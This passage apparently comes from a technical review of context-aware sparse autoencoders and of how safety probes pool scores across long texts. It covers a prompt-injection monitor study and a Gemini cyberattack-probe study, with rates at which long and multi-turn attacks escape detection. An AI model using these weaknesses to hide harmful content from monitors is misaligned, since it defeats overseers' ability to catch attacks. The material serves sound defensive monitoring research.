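where vₛ is a list of numbers computed from the activation at position s. The weights αₜₛ are positive and add up to one, and they depend on how the current activation compares with each earlier one. An ordinary sparse encoder then describes whatever is left over:

nₜ = TopK( Dᵀ(xₜ − Dpₜ) )

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty on the new code, nₜ, alone. The predictable code is not penalised, so representing a topic that continues from earlier tokens adds nothing to the sparsity penalty. The assumption of independence now applies only to the new code.

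The ICLR 2026 version of the paper calls the method Temporal SAE, but *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a different method, which divides the features into a high-level and a low-level group.

Lubana and colleagues trained their method and three types of standard SAE, each on one billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The new method reconstructed activations about as well as the best standard SAE. It explained 73% of the variance on simple stories, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and the two tied at 79% on web text and 75% on code. The predictable part trained alone explained only 29% to 40%.

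In the full method, the predictable part supplies 74% to 81% of the reconstruction, measured by vector length. The paper describes this as in line with the 80% that preceding activations explained, but the two figures measure different things. Used alone, the trained method's predictable part explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, and the new part explains about 65%. The predictable part seems to consist largely of a large component that changes little, while most of the differences between activations remain in the new part.

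### Tests on stories and ambiguous sentences

Lubana and colleagues used short children's stories to see which codes reflect where one event ends and another begins. When they grouped tokens by the similarity of their predictable codes, the groups were continuous stretches of text that corresponded to events. Standard SAE codes grouped tokens by word instead, so every "and" was close to every other "and", wherever it occurred. Another 50 stories, which GPT-5 wrote and labelled, had sharp breaks between events. In these, two tokens had much more similar predictable codes if they belonged to the same event, while standard SAE codes had low similarity in general.

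Grouping by word is a familiar weakness of SAEs, and the independence assumption may not be its only cause. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) found that many features in a widely used set of SAEs correspond mainly to simple statistics of the input. The paper suggests this results from a large imbalance in the training data combined with a lack of complex error signals. Its remedy, which doesn't involve any context, stores a separate contribution to the reconstruction for each token so that the features are free to describe something else.

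To compare slow and fast changes, Lubana and colleagues treated the activations along a story as a signal and split it by frequency. The slow part, made up of the lowest frequencies, contained about half of the signal, and the fast part contained the rest. They then measured how closely the similarities between tokens in each code matched those in each part, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part | Variance explained on simple stories |
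|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 | 60% |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 | 71% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 | 72% |
| Predictable code alone | 0.75 | 0.18 | 11% |
| New code alone | 0.19 | 0.75 | 64% |

The scores for standard SAEs show a moderate bias towards the fast part, but they still capture some of the slow part. The comparison also favours the predictable code, because a weighted average of earlier tokens tends to change slowly whatever is being averaged. Part of the 0.75 therefore follows from the design of the method, and a running average of a standard SAE's codes would be a fairer baseline. The test on the 50 stories has the same problem, because tokens from the same event are usually close together and any slowly changing code will be similar across them.

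In the conference version, Lubana and colleagues project the codes to three dimensions and measure how much their path winds as a story proceeds. For one story, this measure was 2.8 for the predictable code and 76.9 for the model's own activations. The raw activations therefore also jump from token to token, and a standard SAE whose codes jump is to that extent describing them faithfully. Temporal Feature Analysis reveals a smooth component that the jumps would otherwise obscure.

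Lubana and colleagues tested syntax with 50 garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", where a reader first takes "man" for a noun and realizes it is a verb only at the second "the". They compared these with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They reasoned that the model must keep every possible reading open until the object appears, so the codes for the subject and the verb should be about equally similar in both versions. The average similarities were 0.47 and 0.44 for the predictable code, but 0.05 and 0.44 for a BatchTopK SAE.

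They describe this as parsing the sentences correctly, which overstates the result. Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so the activation at "man" cannot include the correction that "the boat" provides. At most, it keeps both readings available. It is also debatable whether a good code should give the same result for both versions, since "old" and "sailors" are different parts of speech and a code that responds to the difference may be capturing a real distinction.

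Only one of the experiments changed the model's behaviour. Lubana and colleagues assigned common words to the nine points of a three-by-three grid and gave Gemma-2-2B a list of 500 words produced by a random walk between neighbouring points. From the list alone, the model learns to predict words that are neighbours on the grid, and its activations come to form a map of the grid. The predictable code reproduced this map clearly, while standard SAEs did so only in part. The researchers then replaced the code for the last word with the code for another point. The model predicted the new point's neighbours for four of the nine points with the predictable code, and for essentially none with standard SAEs. This success is modest, but it shows that at least some of what the predictable code represents affects the model's output.

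### Fragmentation more than omission

Since standard SAEs reconstruct activations about as well as Temporal Feature Analysis does, most of the contextual information that the activations contain probably survives in their features. Suppose a linear probe w can detect a property in the reconstruction x̂ = Df + c. Then

w · x̂ = (Dᵀw) · f + w · c

so the weights Dᵀw detect the same property directly from the feature values. No single feature need correspond to the property, and an analyst who reads the labels one by one may never notice it, but a probe trained on all the features together could still find it.

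The story and garden-path tests compare lists of feature values, so they are sensitive to this kind of splitting. Suppose two dictionary directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and an SAE uses only one at one token and only the other at the next. The two lists of feature values then have a similarity of zero, even though the reconstructions have a similarity of 0.9. A low score in these tests therefore shows that the context is hard to see in the features, but we would have to compare the reconstructions to show that it is missing.

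Standard SAEs probably miss some contextual information. The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs left 21% to 29% of the variance unexplained. Luo and colleagues found that features from earlier tokens recover part of the error that standard SAEs leave, but only when those tokens come from the same document. Because the lost part is contextual, reweighting the current token's features may not recover it.

Temporal Feature Analysis also has limitations. It assumes that the new parts at different tokens are independent, but Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that they need not be. For example, an unexpected name split into four tokens would produce four related surprises in a row. The attention layer is also large, and Luo and colleagues point out that it adds about 1.07 billion parameters to a dictionary of 16,384 features. The predictable code is dense. Across a text it uses roughly 2,000 dictionary directions,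 with no limit on how many are active at once, although its variation fills only 20 to 30 dimensions. Lubana and colleagues demonstrate automatic labelling only for the new code, which behaves much like an ordinary SAE. The predictable code gives an analyst an informative shape, such as a smooth path through a story, but not yet a list of named concepts.

The results also depend on the layer and the SAE. When the researchers trained the method about four-fifths of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, the predictable part no longer dominated. They suggest that deeper layers discard context to predict the next token, and that the assumptions behind standard SAEs may suit those layers. They trained their own SAEs for all the comparisons because existing ones gave "wildly inconsistent" results across sources. An auditor who uses a published SAE therefore can't assume that it represents context the way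 the SAEs in these experiments do.

### Whether one position is the right unit

Defenders of standard SAEs can reply that the model itself works with single activations. An MLP receives only the activation at one position, and any linear readout inside the model works on one activation at a time. On this view, the model cannot yet use a property that appears only in a comparison of several positions, so an SAE should ignore it.

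This is a good argument for a network without attention, but attention can use information from other positions at every layer. An activation before the last attention layer may be ambiguous, because the model can use other tokens to resolve its meaning later. Two passages could produce nearly the same activation at some word and still lead the model to treat that word differently. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the two activations would almost never be identical, but the difference might be too small for an SAE to reproduce. Counting only the information available at a single position treats the model as if it predicted each token from the current one alone.

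The defence is still partly right. An attention head compares two positions using one activation from each, and what it then copies also comes from individual activations. Any account of the model must therefore describe each activation. But these descriptions leave out the relation between activations, which determines where information goes next.

Temporal Feature Analysis doesn't supply that relation either. It uses earlier tokens to describe the current activation better, but it still describes a single activation, and its attention layer has its own weights rather than the model's. In the swapped-boxes example, a better assumption about time could make the original contents and the swap instruction easier to recognise, but it could not combine them before the model does.

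## Sparse autoencoders trained on more than one token

Temporal Feature Analysis relaxes the assumption that tokens are independent, but it needs a large attention layer. Other designs make smaller changes. Temporal SAEs and Persistent SAEs still encode each token separately but link the features of successive tokens. Temporal crosscoders encode several positions together. Turn-averaged and chunk-level SAEs train on the mean activation over a stretch of text, which tests whether averaging can reveal information as well as hide it.

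### Rewarding features for agreeing on adjacent tokens

The topic of a text usually changes slowly, while grammar changes from word to word. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use this difference to sort features. They assign 20% of the dictionary to a high-level group before training and the other 80% to a low-level group. Training uses pairs of adjacent activations, xₜ₋₁ and xₜ, and minimises

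‖xₜ − x̂ₜ(high)‖² + ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ(all)‖² + αC

where x̂ₜ(high) is the reconstruction from the high-level features alone and x̂ₜ(all) uses the whole dictionary. The high-level features therefore have to reconstruct as much as they can, and the low-level features describe the rest. The last term, C, rewards consistency. For a batch of N pairs from different texts, its main part is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp s(zᵢ,ₜ , zᵢ,ₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ,ₜ , zⱼ,ₜ₋₁) ]

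where zᵢ,ₜ is the list of high-level feature values at token t of text i, and s is cosine similarity. It is small when a token's high-level features resemble those of its neighbour more than those of tokens from other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the features could agree perfectly by never changing. When Bhalla and colleagues rewarded agreement alone, probes that used five features became 7 percentage points less accurate at identifying the subject of an exam question, and 10 points less accurate at identifying which question a token came from.

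Like a standard SAE, a trained Temporal SAE takes one activation and returns one list of feature values. It has no more parameters than a standard SAE of the same size. On Gemma-2-2B it explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for a BatchTopK SAE. Probes on its features identified a token's subject and source much better than probes on standard SAE features did, and identified the token's part of speech about as well.

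On average, the Temporal SAE's features were no smoother than the BatchTopK SAE's. Bhalla and colleagues measured the largest jump each feature made between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation itself, and the average was 0.13 for both. Within the Temporal SAE, the average was 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for low-level ones, so training had mostly sorted steady and jumpy behaviour into separate groups of features.

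The distance between the paired tokens also affects what the features represent. In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, the researchers paired each token with a random one from the previous 25 or so instead of its neighbour. Accuracy at identifying the source question rose by 11 points, and accuracy at identifying part of speech fell by 10.

Steady features make averages over a text more informative. Bhalla and colleagues compared each feature's mean value in the chosen and rejected responses of a dataset where people had picked the better of two chatbot responses. In the Temporal SAE, the features that differed most included some for violence and crime, as expected, but also some for formal language and quotations. The unexpected features led the researchers to a flaw in the data. Rejected responses tended to be longer and more formal because people often preferred a short, irrelevant reply to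 a harmful one. The researchers also ran the comparison with a Matryoshka SAE, which likewise trains a small dictionary inside a larger one but has no reward for consistency, and found features such as "specific bicycle components".

### A decay rate for each feature

Whereas Bhalla and colleagues decide in advance how many features should change slowly, Luo and colleagues let training determine how long each feature should last. They started from the finding that the signal along a standard feature's direction fades more slowly in real documents than in sequences of unrelated sentences. In real documents, it faded roughly as a power of the distance from the token where the feature fired, with an exponent of 0.32. On that curve, 14% of the signal found one token later is still there 512 tokens later. In the unrelated sentences, the exponent was about 0.9, which leaves less than 1%.

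Feature activations do persist across tokens, but standard SAEs lose little reconstruction accuracy by not using this. Luo and colleagues added each feature's value at the preceding token, multiplied by a fitted weight, to the current reconstruction. This removed only 0.89% of a BatchTopK SAE's remaining error on Pythia-160M and about 0.4% on Gemma-2-2B. The correction could only add more of the same features in the same directions, so a more flexible one might reduce the error further.

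A Persistent SAE gives each feature a state h, which it updates at every token:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Here aₜ is the feature's ordinary sparse value at token t, and λ is a number between 0 and 0.999 that training sets separately for each feature. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states instead of the sparse values. The loss doesn't reward smoothness, so λ grows only if carrying a feature forward helps reconstruction.

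If the feature does not fire again, its state after n tokens is λⁿ times what it was. The state halves after ln(½) / ln λ tokens, which is about 7 for λ = 0.9 and 69 for λ = 0.99. Most features had a much shorter memory. On Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13 and the 95th percentile was 0.44, so at least 95% of the features had a half-life of less than one token. The learned distribution was nearly the same whether λ started at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Larger models had somewhat longer memories, but the median λ for Pythia-12B was still only 0.34. For reconstruction, treating tokens as independent therefore seems a reasonable approximation for most features.

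The Persistent SAE's recurrence adds only one parameter per feature, or 16,384 in all. Its main drawback is that values carried over from earlier tokens accumulate, so 475 to 560 features have nonzero states at a typical token, compared with about 20 active features in a standard SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, the Persistent SAE and BatchTopK both explained 73% of the variance. When the decoder could use only the 20 largest states, the Persistent SAE explained 69%, slightly less than the 72% BatchTopK explained under the same limit.

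The benefit is in the slowest 1% of features. Luo and colleagues joined sentences from four exam subjects into one text and compared the states of these features at different tokens. Average similarity was 0.57 higher between tokens from the same subject than between tokens from different subjects. For the same features' sparse values, before the running average, the gap was only 0.03. These sparse values changed more from token to token than those of a standard SAE, and many of the features fired at punctuation and conjunctions, where models tend to gather context. An analyst reading these features one token at a time would see little of the subject, which becomes clear only after averaging over recent tokens.

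### Detecting a prompt injection after 350 tokens

Luo and colleagues also tested whether slow features could help a safety monitor. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. A monitor needs a signal that lasts, because the agent may act on those instructions much later.

The researchers took records of a Llama-3.3-70B agent doing banking, travel and office tasks, some with injections and some without. Of the records with injections, they kept only those where the attack failed, because a successful attack might make the agent do something like transfer money to the attacker, which a monitor could flag without noticing the injection. A separate model, Gemma-2-2B, read each record. The researchers trained a probe on Gemma's activations, or on SAE features computed from them, at the last token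 of the untrusted text, and applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later.

At the end of the untrusted text, standard SAEs and the fast features of the Persistent SAE gave the best detection. After that point, their accuracy fell towards chance, while slow features kept a clearer signal. The slow features also had the largest effect on the monitor's own judgement. When the researchers asked Gemma whether the record contained an injection and shifted its activation along a direction built from these features, its preference for "yes" over "no" changed consistently at every distance. Directions from standard SAEs had small effects or pushed the answer the wrong way.

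Memory alone can't explain a signal that lasts for 350 tokens. The paper's examples of slow Gemma features have λ between 0.77 and 0.92, which means half-lives of roughly 3 to 8 tokens. At λ = 0.92, less than a trillionth of the original value would remain after 350 tokens, and even at 0.99 only 3% would. Luo and colleagues suggest that the same features also fire again, because the model's later activations still reflect the injection. This is probably the main source of the signal at long distances. The learned decay rates may therefore be most useful for identifying directions that the model keeps using.

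The comparison doesn't show that standard features lose the information, because a probe that works at one position can fail later if the model has moved the information to another direction, as Bogdan and Lindsey found for the traits of a previous character. Training a new probe at each distance would show how much of the information remains. The study also concerns a model that reads the agent's record, so it doesn't show that slow features affect what the agent does.

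### Encoding several positions together

Temporal and Persistent SAEs both compute a feature's value from one activation at a time, even if they then combine values over time. A crosscoder reads several activations at once. As *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) describes, these can come from different layers, models or positions. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explains the usual version for layers, in which each layer has its own encoder and decoder weights but all of them share one list of features. Applied to a window of n positions, the same construction gives

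f = σ(W₁x₁ + … + Wₙxₙ + b), x̂ₖ = Dₖf + cₖ

The loss sums the reconstruction errors at all n positions and limits the number of active features once for the whole window. A feature that describes the entire window is therefore penalized once instead of at every token.

Separate weights for each position also let a feature respond to order. In the earlier example of two six-token replies, a feature that weighted the refusal direction negatively at the first three positions and positively at the last three would fire on the reply that ends in a refusal but not on the other.

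The number of parameters grows with the length of the window. An SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma-2-2B has about 75 million parameters, so a crosscoder of this form that reads five positions would need nearly 380 million. It would also need another way to represent patterns longer than its window.

*Crosscoding Through Time* introduces temporal crosscoders and TempBench, a set of synthetic and real-world tasks for comparing how well different designs capture structure over time. Temporal crosscoders came first in both synthetic settings and in two of the four real-world ones, more first places than any other design.

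The most notable result concerns backtracking, when a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Temporal crosscoders detected it at a rate 40% higher than conventional SAEs and were 15% more effective at inducing it. These are relative gains, so the 40% could mean a rise from 50% to 70% or from 5% to 7%, and a monitor that detected only 7% of cases would be of little use. Backtracking is also a favourable test for temporal crosscoders, because it is a change between one stretch of text and the next.

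### Training on the average of a whole turn

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) deliberately average away the differences between tokens. For each turn in a conversation, they compute the mean x̄ of the activations at all its tokens and train an ordinary SAE to minimise ‖x̄ − dec(enc(x̄))‖², where enc and dec are its encoder and decoder. This gives one list of at most a few hundred active features per turn, regardless of the turn's length.

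A simple calculation shows why this can help. Suppose every activation in a 100-token turn contains a constant component of length 1 for the tone of the reply and a component of length 5 that is specific to the token. If the token-specific components are all perpendicular to one another and to the tone, the tone accounts for 1/26 of the squared length of each activation, or about 4%. In the mean of the 100 activations, the tone still has length 1, but the token-specific components average to a vector of length 5/√100 = 0.5. The tone now accounts for 1/1.25 of the squared length, or 80%. An SAE with a limited number of features will use few of them for the tone when it makes up only 4% of each activation, but it can hardly reconstruct the mean well without representing the tone.

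Der and colleagues trained their SAEs, which have 32,768 features with about 128 active at a time, on an open chat model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured error as the average squared reconstruction error divided by the average squared length of the target, so an SAE that always output zero would score 1.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
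| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-averaged SAE does worse on single tokens than outputting nothing would. The per-token SAE also does poorly on averages, because the mean of many activations is unlike any activation in its training data. An analyst who averages activations and passes the mean through a published SAE would have this problem.

The nested SAE avoids most of the trade-off, with errors only slightly higher than those of the two specialised SAEs. It uses the full dictionary to reconstruct single tokens, and a second loss term trains half of the features to reconstruct the turn average on their own.

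### A wrong answer and other examples

In one conversation, the model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, but the correct answer is 88. Der and colleagues compared the active features of the turn-averaged SAE with those of the per-token SAE. They ranked the per-token features by the sum of their values over the turn. The turn-averaged features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and another for confidently stating false mathematical facts. The per-token features concerned digits and numerical reasoning, and none indicated an error. The nested SAE also had a feature for wrong answers to puzzles.

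An auditor would want to know that a model represents its own answer as wrong, but the labels may overstate what the features represent. A feature could get the label about digit puzzles by responding to a kind of puzzle that the model usually gets wrong, whether or not a particular answer was right. Replacing 95 with 88 in the same sentence would help distinguish these explanations. The comparison also depends on how the researchers summarised the per-token features, since a feature that fired strongly only on "95" might not have been among the 128 largest sums.

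Der and colleagues chose this example by hand, browsing results from 316,000 held-out turns for cases that illustrated the contrast. The examples show that turn-averaged features can reveal something that summed per-token features don't, but not how often this happens. The same applies to two documents of about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, which they selected from a pool of around 50. On a paper about rendering grass in 3D scenes, the turn-averaged SAE had features for computer graphics and the per-token SAE had none among its top features, even though the turn-averaged SAE was trained on turns about 150 times shorter on average.

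### Telling texts apart and describing them

Der and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 2,000 held-out turns. Claude saw the labels of a turn's active features and had to pick that turn from ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. It did best with per-token features ranked by their maximum value in the turn, choosing correctly 95.0% of the time, compared with 87.0% for per-token features ranked by their sum and 73.9% for turn-averaged features.

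The order changed when the judge chose which features described a turn more completely. Claude first wrote a summary of each turn with 24 fields, such as topic, tone and degree of certainty, then compared two lists of feature labels with the summary. Turn-averaged features won 87.9% of their comparisons overall and 79.7% of those against per-token features ranked by maximum. In a separate test, the judge ranked five lists at once and put the turn-averaged features first 44% of the time.

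Both results make sense because taking the maximum preserves rare words, which help identify a text but reveal little about its tone or purpose. The better method therefore depends on what an auditor is looking for. Monitoring for a single password or chemical name needs features that respond to particular tokens, but averages may work better for detecting a hostile or evasive manner.

It is uncertain how much better turn-averaged features are for description. Their win rate ranged from 62.7% to 83.1% in three set-ups, but was 49.1%, no better than chance, when Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format. The researchers concluded that this last set-up was unreliable. Turn-averaged features also scored slightly higher than summed per-token features, 0.663 compared with 0.647, on a measure that uses no judge and instead calculates the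 similarity between embeddings of the labels and of the summary fields.

The labelling method may account for part of the difference. Claude labelled turn-averaged features from whole turns, but labelled per-token features from texts with the most active tokens marked. The labels of turn-averaged features are therefore likely to describe whole turns even if the features are similar to per-token ones.

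Turn-averaged features also make attribution graphs much smaller. With 128 active features in each of four layers, a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens has about 128,000 possible nodes if features are computed for each token, but about 5,000 if they are averaged over each turn. Der and colleagues used a turn-averaged graph to study a 14-turn conversation in which the model refused a request, then complied, and then produced repetitive nonsense. They traced the nonsense back through a feature for jailbreak prompts, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, to earlier features for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers. The per-token graph had no jailbreak feature, and tracing back through it led to features such as "JSON".

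The researchers assembled this one graph by hand, and larger tests did not favour turn-averaging. In 300 conversations, they changed source features and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The predictions agreed with the effects for all three kinds of SAE, but least well for the turn-averaged one. A smaller graph is easier to read but leaves out more of the model's computation. Nested SAEs accounted for the largest share of that computation and turn-averaged SAEs for the smallest.

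### Learning from passages and their neighbours

Ordinary text has no turns, but an SAE can train on passages of any length. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, took pairs of adjacent passages of 32 to 512 tokens, which they call chunks, and ran each through the model separately so that neither could influence the other's activations. If μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations of two such chunks and x̂(μ_A) is the SAE's output for the first, the three versions of their method differ in what that output should match:

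- Mean-Chunk minimises ‖x̂(μ_A) − μ_A‖², so it reconstructs the chunk it received.
- Cross-Chunk minimises ‖x̂(μ_A) − μ_B‖², and the same with A and B exchanged, so it predicts the neighbouring chunk.
- Joint-Chunk does both, using the whole dictionary for reconstruction and half of it for prediction.

Mean-Chunk is close to a turn-averaged SAE and can retain anything that remains after averaging, including favourite words and formatting. Cross-Chunk's training encourages it to discard such details unless they also help to predict the next passage. For example, if one passage describes an eruption's lava and the next describes the evacuations, they share the event.

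Wang and colleagues trained these designs, along with a BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE, on the same billion tokens from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, each with 65,536 features. They drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and counted those that responded to a stable concept that no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain. The share was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for BatchTopK. Mean-Chunk explained 93.8% of the variance in chunk averages, which can't be compared with variance explained for single tokens because the target is different.

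In a retrieval test, the researchers took one passage from a pair and used each SAE's features to find the other among passages of the same length. The two passages had few words in common. The correct passage ranked in the top five 77.0% of the time for Cross-Chunk and 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the best of the token-level designs. The test favours Cross-Chunk because it was trained on almost the same task, recognising what neighbouring passages share.

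A test of backtracking is more informative about monitoring. A feature that fires on "wait" may look like a backtracking detector, but it would also fire on a request to wait by the entrance and miss a description of a traveller who finds the road blocked and turns around. Wang and colleagues found the best backtracking feature in each dictionary and fixed its threshold. They then rewrote passages to remove the cue words but keep the change of plan. The Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from the BatchTopK and Temporal SAEs detected less than 5%.

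The Temporal SAE had the highest recall across the study's five kinds of reasoning when the passages kept their original cue words. An auditor who tested only on natural examples would have preferred it, and might not have noticed how much its backtracking feature depended on particular words. However, the low figures for token-level SAEs are for the best single feature, so the information may be split across several features rather than absent.

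### Costs, assumptions and independent tests

These designs all need far fewer extra parameters than the billion that Temporal Feature Analysis adds, but each has its own drawbacks and replaces the assumption that tokens are independent with a different one.

| Design | Assumption in place of independent tokens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | A fixed share of features should agree on adjacent tokens | Someone has to choose the share and the distance between paired tokens |
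| Persistent SAE | Each feature fades at its own constant rate | Hundreds of features have nonzero states at each token |
| Temporal crosscoder | Features describe patterns within a window of positions | Parameters grow with the length of the window |
| Chunk-level SAE | One list of features can describe a passage, and in Cross-Chunk also predict its neighbour | Loses detail about single tokens |
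| Turn-averaged SAE | One list of features can describe a whole turn | Loses detail about single tokens, most of which the nested version keeps |

Most of these SAEs still assume some independence. Turn-averaged and Mean-Chunk SAEs treat successive turns or passages as unrelated, as a standard SAE does with tokens. A Persistent SAE's constant decay rate is also a simplification. A topic can end abruptly at a new paragraph, and the signal that Luo and colleagues measured faded more slowly at long distances than any constant rate would produce.

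Temporal SAEs are the only one of these designs that several other research teams have tested, and the results are mixed. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) applied one to a sample of reasoning by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and grouped tokens by their features. The groups lasted 4.6 tokens on average, against 2.2 to 2.6 for a standard SAE and other baselines, so the features were steadier, as intended. But the changes from one group to the next did not match the phases of the model's reasoning.

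Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs on the same two models as Bhalla and colleagues. On Gemma-2-2B, both groups found that high-level features were smoother than low-level ones, with scores of 0.10 and 0.15 (lower is smoother), although Luo and colleagues' SAE explained 70% of the variance, 3 points less than BatchTopK. On Pythia-160M, Luo and colleagues found the opposite order, with scores of 0.18 for high-level features and 0.11 for low-level ones, compared with the 0.09 and 0.17 that Bhalla and colleagues had reported. The two groups used slightly different versions of the model and may have weighted the parts of the loss differently, but an auditor would not want the meaning of "high-level" to depend on such choices.

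These tests are also biased, because each comes from a group proposing a competing method. Researchers have begun to rely on Temporal SAEs without testing them further. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, uses them to track reasoning features during reinforcement learning, on the grounds that reasoning extends over many tokens.

So far, the evidence for Persistent SAEs, temporal crosscoders and chunk-level SAEs comes from the groups that designed them. Turn-averaging has some indirect outside support. Mean-Chunk applies nearly the same idea to a different model, using ordinary documents instead of conversations, and it also produced more features for high-level concepts. Wang and colleagues tested whether those features responded to a stable concept in new texts, which is a stricter test than comparing the features' labels with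 a summary.

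## How probes combine scores across a long text

Just as a turn-averaged SAE describes a whole turn with an average, a safety monitor built on a probe has to pool its per-token scores into one decision about a whole text, such as whether to block a request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained several probe designs on the same short texts and tested them on very long ones. The designs missed between 0% and 99% of the attacks, depending largely on how they pooled their scores.

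### Seven pooling rules

Let sₜ = w · xₜ + b be the probe's score at token t of a text with T tokens, and suppose the monitor flags any text whose pooled score is above zero. Ten adjacent tokens in the middle of the text contain a harmful request and score +8 each, and every other token scores −0.5. The table gives the results for texts of 30 and 10,000 tokens.

| Rule | Score for the text | 30 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
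|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_T | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean | (1/T) Σₜ sₜ | 2.33 | −0.49 |
| Maximum | maxₜ sₜ | 8 | 8 |
| Exponential moving average | maxₜ eₜ, where eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁ and e₀ = 0 | 7.99 | 7.99 |
| Rolling mean | maxₜ (sₜ₋ₙ₊₁ + … + sₜ)/n | 8 | 8 |
| Attention | Σₜ aₜ(v · xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ) | 7.89 | 0.60 |
| MultiMax | Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ · xₜ) | 8 | 8 |

In this example, the moving average uses α = 0.5, and the rolling mean covers n = 10 tokens. An attention probe learns two directions, q and v, where q sets how much weight a token gets and v sets what the token contributes. The example assumes that v · xₜ equals sₜ and that q · xₜ is 5 higher at the ten harmful tokens than elsewhere. MultiMax learns one direction vₕ per head and adds up the heads' maxima. The example uses a single head, so MultiMax gives the same result as the maximum.

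The mean score is (10 × 8 − 20 × 0.5)/30 = 2.33 in the short text and (10 × 8 − 9,990 × 0.5)/10,000 = −0.49 in the long one. The mean falls to zero when the text is 170 tokens long, so a mean probe would miss this request in any longer text. Averaging the activations first and then scoring the average gives the same number, because the probe is linear.

Mean probes remain popular partly because they take little compute to train. Anthropic explains that each text needs only one vector, and every token still contributes to it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers proposed using an exponential moving average to make these probes work better on long texts. They train the probe with the mean, then switch to the moving average when they run the probe.

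Attention pooling also dilutes the signal, though more slowly. In the example, each harmful token gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of a harmless one. But the weights add up to one over the whole text, so at 10,000 tokens the 9,990 harmless ones together get 87% of the total. At 900,000 tokens the pooled score is −0.49, almost as low as it would be without the request. For the harmful tokens to keep the same share of the weight, the ratio would have to grow in proportion to the length of the text, and training on short texts does little to teach a probe such a large ratio.

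### Why the maximum raises false alarms

The maximum has the opposite problem. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by chance, independently of the others. The probability that a text of T harmless tokens triggers the monitor is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᵀ

which is about 1% for 1,000 tokens and 99.99% for 900,000. To keep false alarms at 1% for the longer text, no more than about one harmless token in 90 million could cross the threshold. Scores at neighbouring tokens are correlated in practice, so chance crossings come in clusters and the rate should grow more slowly than this. But a threshold that someone has set on short texts will still be too low for long ones.

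Moving averages and rolling means reduce the effect of a stray high score, but they also weaken a real signal that occupies only one token. A stray token with a score of 8 gives a maximum of 8, a moving average of 3.75 and a rolling mean of 0.35. With a threshold of 4, either average would exclude the stray token and still flag the ten-token request.

Both rules depend on which tokens are adjacent, but they discard most information about order because they keep only the largest value, not where it occurs. In the earlier example, one six-token reply began with a refusal and the other ended with one. A rolling mean over three tokens gives 0.9 for both, and the moving average gives 0.79 and 0.80. The covariance pooling in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) records how the entries of the activations vary together across a text, which a mean can't do, but shuffling the activations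 wouldn't change its result.

### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests closely resemble legitimate security work and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming questions. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model. All except the linear ones passed each activation through a small two-layer network before pooling.

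The 3,175 training texts included 1,928 short attacks but only 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and none of the texts were long. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on the validation texts. They used the same validation texts to set the threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. These texts were also all short, so the procedure did not penalise probes for false alarms on long texts.

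The harmless long texts in the final test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and most were computer code. The long attacks were similar but contained a harmful request that made up a tiny part of the text.

The probe that the researchers selected for further work combines attention with a rolling window. For each window of ten tokens it computes

Σ aₜ(v · xₜ) / Σ aₜ

with both sums over the window, and it then takes the largest result in the text. The weights compare a token only with its neighbours, so adding more text elsewhere can't take weight away from the request.

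| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long texts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
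| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 3.28% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 9.84% |
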